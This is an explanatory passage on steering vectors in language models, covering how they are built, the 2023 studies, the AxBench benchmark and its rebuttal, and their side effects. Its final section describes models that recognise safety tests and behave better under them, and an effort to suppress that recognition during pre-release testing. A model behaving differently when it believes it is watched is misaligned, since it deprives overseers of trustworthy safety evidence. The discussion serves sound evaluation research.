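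The work on registers also shows that more detailed interpretability analysis can help repair existing models without retraining. Darcet and colleagues needed only norms and probes to justify adding registers, but their remedy required a new training run. Jiang and colleagues had to identify particular neurons and intervene on them to fix models that had already been trained.

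## Steering vectors

Jiang and colleagues repaired image models by changing a few activations while the models ran. A steering vector similarly changes a language model's activations to alter what it writes, for example to make its answers more truthful. Unlike ROME, it doesn't change the weights, so an engineer can turn it up, down or off at any time. Defenders of interpretability cited steering vectors as a useful product of the field, and the method does work. But engineers could build them without understanding a mechanism, and a written instruction worked better on the main benchmark for such methods.

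### How to make one

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as cheerful sentences and gloomy ones.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set, and subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one. The result is the steering vector.
4. When the model processes a new prompt, multiply the vector by a chosen strength, add it to the activations at the same layer, and let the model finish its calculation.

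In symbols, with c for the strength and h for the activations of a token in the new prompt:

h′ = h + c · (average of h₊ − average of h₋)

Suppose a model had only three activations per token at the chosen layer, and produced these:

| Sentence | Activations |
|---|---|
| Cheerful, first | 3, 1, 4 |
| Cheerful, second | 5, 1, 2 |
| Gloomy, first | 1, 1, 2 |
| Gloomy, second | 1, 1, 4 |

The averages are (4, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 3), so the steering vector is (3, 0, 0). The second activation is the same in every sentence and cancels out. The third varies for some reason unrelated to mood, and averaging removes that variation. Adding the vector with a strength of 2 changes a token's activations from (0, 2, 1) to (6, 2, 1).

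A real model has far more activations (1,600 per token in GPT-2 XL) and noisier averages, so more pairs usually give a better vector. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over many pairs of good and bad examples of a behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers. They then add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, or subtract it to get the opposite behaviour.

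Researchers had edited activations before. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Its activations encoded the board, and editing them changed its moves. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reports that simple vector arithmetic was enough to make these edits, because the network recorded each piece as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

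### The 2023 experiments

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to its activations on the prompt "I hate you because". The model's completion changed from calling the person disgusting to calling the person beautiful. They disclosed that they printed the best of three completions for these demonstrations, so their measurements are better evidence than these examples.

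In one, they gave the model the start of a sentence about speaking to a friend and generated 200 completions with a vector made from the word "weddings" and an empty prompt. They tried the vector at each of the model's 48 layers. At layer 6, more than 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector.

They also found that a vector can have an effect its prompts don't suggest. Subtracting "I hate talking about weddings" from "I love talking about weddings" steers the model towards weddings, although both prompts mention weddings. An engineer therefore has to try a vector to find out what it does.

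Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted more truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and worked mainly with LLaMA-7B. Their method, inference-time intervention, works on individual attention heads:

- They trained a probe on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones. The best head was right 83.3% of the time, while many heads did no better than chance.
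- They picked the 48 most accurate heads and, for each, took the direction from the average false answer to the average true one.
- While the model wrote its answer, they shifted each of those heads along its direction by 15 times the normal spread of its activations.

The table compares this with other methods, each limited to a small share of the questions. A model could avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

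| Method | Truthful and informative | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Prompting and intervention | 51.4% | 53.5% |

The intervention beat fine-tuning but not prompting, and it added only about two points to the main score when combined with prompting. The gains were larger in instruction-tuned models. Alpaca and Vicuna, both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, rose from 32.5% to 65.1% and from 51.5% to 74.0%, respectively.

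Li and colleagues ran two controls. Shifting the heads in a random direction left the score at 31.2%, so the gain did not come from simply disturbing the model. Shifting all the heads gave 35.4%, against 42.3% for the selected heads in the same test. Locating the relevant heads therefore helped here, whereas causal tracing had not helped to choose a layer for editing a fact.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied similar methods to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and many other concepts. To make a "reading vector", they ran a model on many texts, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and found the main direction in which the activations differed. They also made a new "contrast vector" for each question from the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". They then trained an adapter, a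 small add-on to the weights, to imitate the contrast vector's effect.

The scores below are for two Llama 2 chat models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They are not comparable with the scores in the previous table. In the last row, the researchers did not change the activations and instead asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
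|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Trained adapter | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Asking for a rating | 32.2% | 50.3% |

Telling the models to be truthful did not raise their accuracy, which favours steering. But asking the larger model for ratings achieved most of the improvement of the best steering method, and the contrast vector needs more than three times the usual computation. Steering had a clear advantage for the smaller model.

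Zou and colleagues also showed that a good probe can make a poor steering vector. They looked for a direction that represented how desirable a situation was. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, predicted desirability best, but adding it to the activations barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between the average activations for more and less desirable situations worked much better, as the same method had for Li and colleagues.

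### What the defenders made of it

In the August 2023 essay against interpretability, Charbel-Raphaël dismissed the hope of controlling a model through its internals as a new form of prompt engineering or fine-tuning. A junior interpretability researcher replied in the comments that this kind of control was the strongest reason for working in the field, citing a study of a maze-solving network, by a group that included Turner, in which changing the activations changed where the network headed. Controlling a model's goals in this way would not require reverse-engineering the whole model.

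The commenter also predicted in the reply that methods like steering vectors are more likely to work if people come to understand neural networks much better. The commenter compared interpretability to medicine, where doctors can now turn the immune system against cancer even though much of biology is still poorly understood.

The medical comparison fits the evidence better than the prediction does, because none of the 2023 methods required anyone to know how a model computes its answers. Li and colleagues wrote that they made "no claims about mechanistically understanding" what their intervention does. Turner and colleagues were surprised that adding activations from separate runs worked, since nobody had trained the model for it. Zou and colleagues contrasted their approach with circuit analysis and doubted that circuits could fully explain a network, because networks often still work well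 when researchers remove entire layers.

These methods did need the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, an idea older than the research on circuits. Researchers did arithmetic on word vectors in 2013, and others added a "smile" direction to an image generator in 2016. In 2022, researchers steered language models with vectors found by a slower process of trial and correction, which Turner and colleagues later simplified.

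Like the work on attention sinks, steering vectors therefore provide little evidence that reverse-engineering is useful. They barely meet a definition of interpretability that requires an explanation, though Li and colleagues' probes identified which attention heads carry information about truth. Turner and colleagues also argued that steering is evidence for the theory behind it, since the model must use any direction that changes its output.

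In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël admitted having been overconfident about control through a model's internals, and cited representation engineering as one of the main reasons for viewing interpretability more favourably. This is consistent with Charbel-Raphaël's continued doubts about mechanistic techniques, because representation engineering is not one of them.

### AxBench and the reply to it

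The 2023 studies used different models, tasks and scores, which made steering hard to compare with simpler methods. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, among them Potts, released AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well a method can make a model bring a given topic into its answers. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it is fluent, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it includes the topic. The benchmark then combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

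score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/topic)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a method cannot make up for garbled text by mentioning the topic often.

Prompting worked best, and did much better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. For each prompt, the researchers had another language model write an instruction to include the topic, then put it before the user's request. Methods that add a fixed direction to the activations did poorly.

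AxBench's results were worst for sparse autoencoders, which had become the most popular tool in interpretability. They also provide steering vectors, because each feature they find has its own direction. In 2024 Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its Claude models, which then kept bringing up the bridge whatever the subject. On AxBench, steering with sparse autoencoder features did worse than the simple baselines.

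This judgment did not cover all steering methods. The better steering on Potts's list of payoffs came from causal abstraction, a different line of work from sparse autoencoders. Researchers can also train a steering direction on examples, which makes the method similar to fine-tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They suspected that the features had the wrong labels. AxBench had taken its labels from a public database of feature descriptions written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts that users had already tagged by topic on 11 Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and matched features to the tags they predicted best. A feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, would be labelled "baseball".

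They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them. With these changes, steering Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums. It nearly matched prompting on the topic score alone, but prompting was still ahead on the overall score.

Three features of the comparison favour steering:

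- They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they tested topics that the autoencoder represents well. An engineer may need a topic that it has no feature for.
- They took the LoRA score from the original benchmark and did not train LoRA on the new topics. Prompting did better on the new topics than on the old ones, so LoRA might have done better too.
- AxBench's judge is a language model that sometimes gave a topic score of 0 to answers on the right topic. This probably hurt every method, but they did not measure by how much.

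Their result still corrects the earlier conclusion, since much of the original failure came from poor labels and a single strength setting rather than the features themselves. They also found that features matched to tags only by observing activations usually changed the output as the tag suggested, which is useful to researchers who want to check what a feature means.

Jørgensen and Hansen thought the comparison with prompting could seem unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But that doesn't matter to an engineer, because if a model already follows instructions, prompting is simpler than steering. Prompting also doesn't require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to models online generally don't provide.

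The argument for steering is stronger where instructions fail, such as in a model without instruction training. In a later version of their paper, Turner and colleagues tried to make OPT, an open model from Meta, continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. Disfluency measures how unnatural the text is, and relevance measures how well the continuation fits the review.

| Method | Success | Disfluency | Relevance |
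|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 8.95 | 0.430 |
| Prompting | 30.7% | 53.5 | 0.298 |
| Activation addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 0.387 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 0.311 |
| PREADD | 63.1% | 68.4 | 0.253 |

FUDGE and PREADD change the probabilities of the next word rather than the activations. Activation addition beat prompting on every measure. FUDGE succeeded more often than activation addition with about the same loss of fluency, but its text was less relevant. Some of these figures come from an earlier paper that used different settings, so small differences are not very meaningful.

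Charbel-Raphaël's review mentions Sieve, a company that used sparse-autoencoder features to steer a model for a customer whose prompts often exceeded 10,000 tokens. Sieve reported that even leading models ignored written instructions at that length, and that its own method had almost no effect on unrelated prompts. Sieve was describing its own work, and Charbel-Raphaël thought it might still be a toy example, but the problem came from a real customer and prompting had been tried.

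### Side effects

Adding a vector strong enough to change one behaviour usually disturbs others. The 2023 papers reported small side effects, partly because of what they measured. Turner and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL to complete nearly 30,000 sentences of general knowledge with and without the wedding vector, and found a negligible difference. But each answer was a single token, so the test would have missed damage that builds up over a paragraph. In the film-review test, where the model wrote longer text, steering made fluency 1.5 to 3 times worse. Turner and colleagues did not examine the effect on reasoning.

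Steering made Li and colleagues' models worse at predicting ordinary web text. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, raising its perplexity from about 9 to 12, and Vicuna's loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, doubling its perplexity. Vicuna's truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose only to 74.0%, because more of its answers avoided the question. The same intervention slightly improved LLaMA-7B on three other question sets, including a rise from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They thought this gain was probably due to the similar format of the questions.

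The side effects can be small when researchers train the change into the model. Zou and colleagues used their adapters to make two models less immoral and less power-seeking in text-based adventure games. The models earned about as many points as before, but their immorality and power-seeking scores fell only modestly, by 4% to 7%.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that many steering methods are unreliable under more thorough tests and often fail outside the setup they were designed for. Steering also tends to lower a model's general performance, often by a large amount, and many papers don't check for this or measure it in ways that understate it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage", which they think makes it less useful in production.

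Steering takes almost no extra computation, unlike a long prompt. A fixed vector requires one addition per layer, and Li and colleagues showed how to build the shift permanently into a model's existing weights.

### Steering in tests before release

Developers' most distinctive use of steering is in testing models, where damage from steering matters less than in a product. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A prompt cannot easily solve this, since telling a model that a situation is real may only draw its attention to whether it is.

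Anthropic tried to get round the problem with steering. According to the safety report, or system card, that it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, then checked whether the model behaved worse. In some tests, it did. Behavioural testing alone could have shown that the model sometimes mentions being tested, but not how it would act in the same situation if it were less suspicious of a test.

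Suppressing a model's representation of being tested is a better payoff than steering a chatbot towards a topic, because the obvious simpler method is weak. The main alternative is to build tests that look more like real use, but this takes more work and the model may still detect that it is being tested. Suppressing the representation may also weaken something else, such as general caution, and the model could then misbehave for reasons unrelated to the test. Testers can partly check for this by adding random vectors of the same size, as Li and colleagues did in 2023. Testers also cannot be sure that they have found every direction that represents being tested, so good behaviour after steering does not prove that the model would behave well in real use.

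The method requires finding a direction that affects the model's behavior, but not knowing how the model detects that it is being tested. Developers have published much less about steering the models that customers use. Prompting and further training already serve most purposes for those models, and customers would notice the damage steering does to a model's performance.
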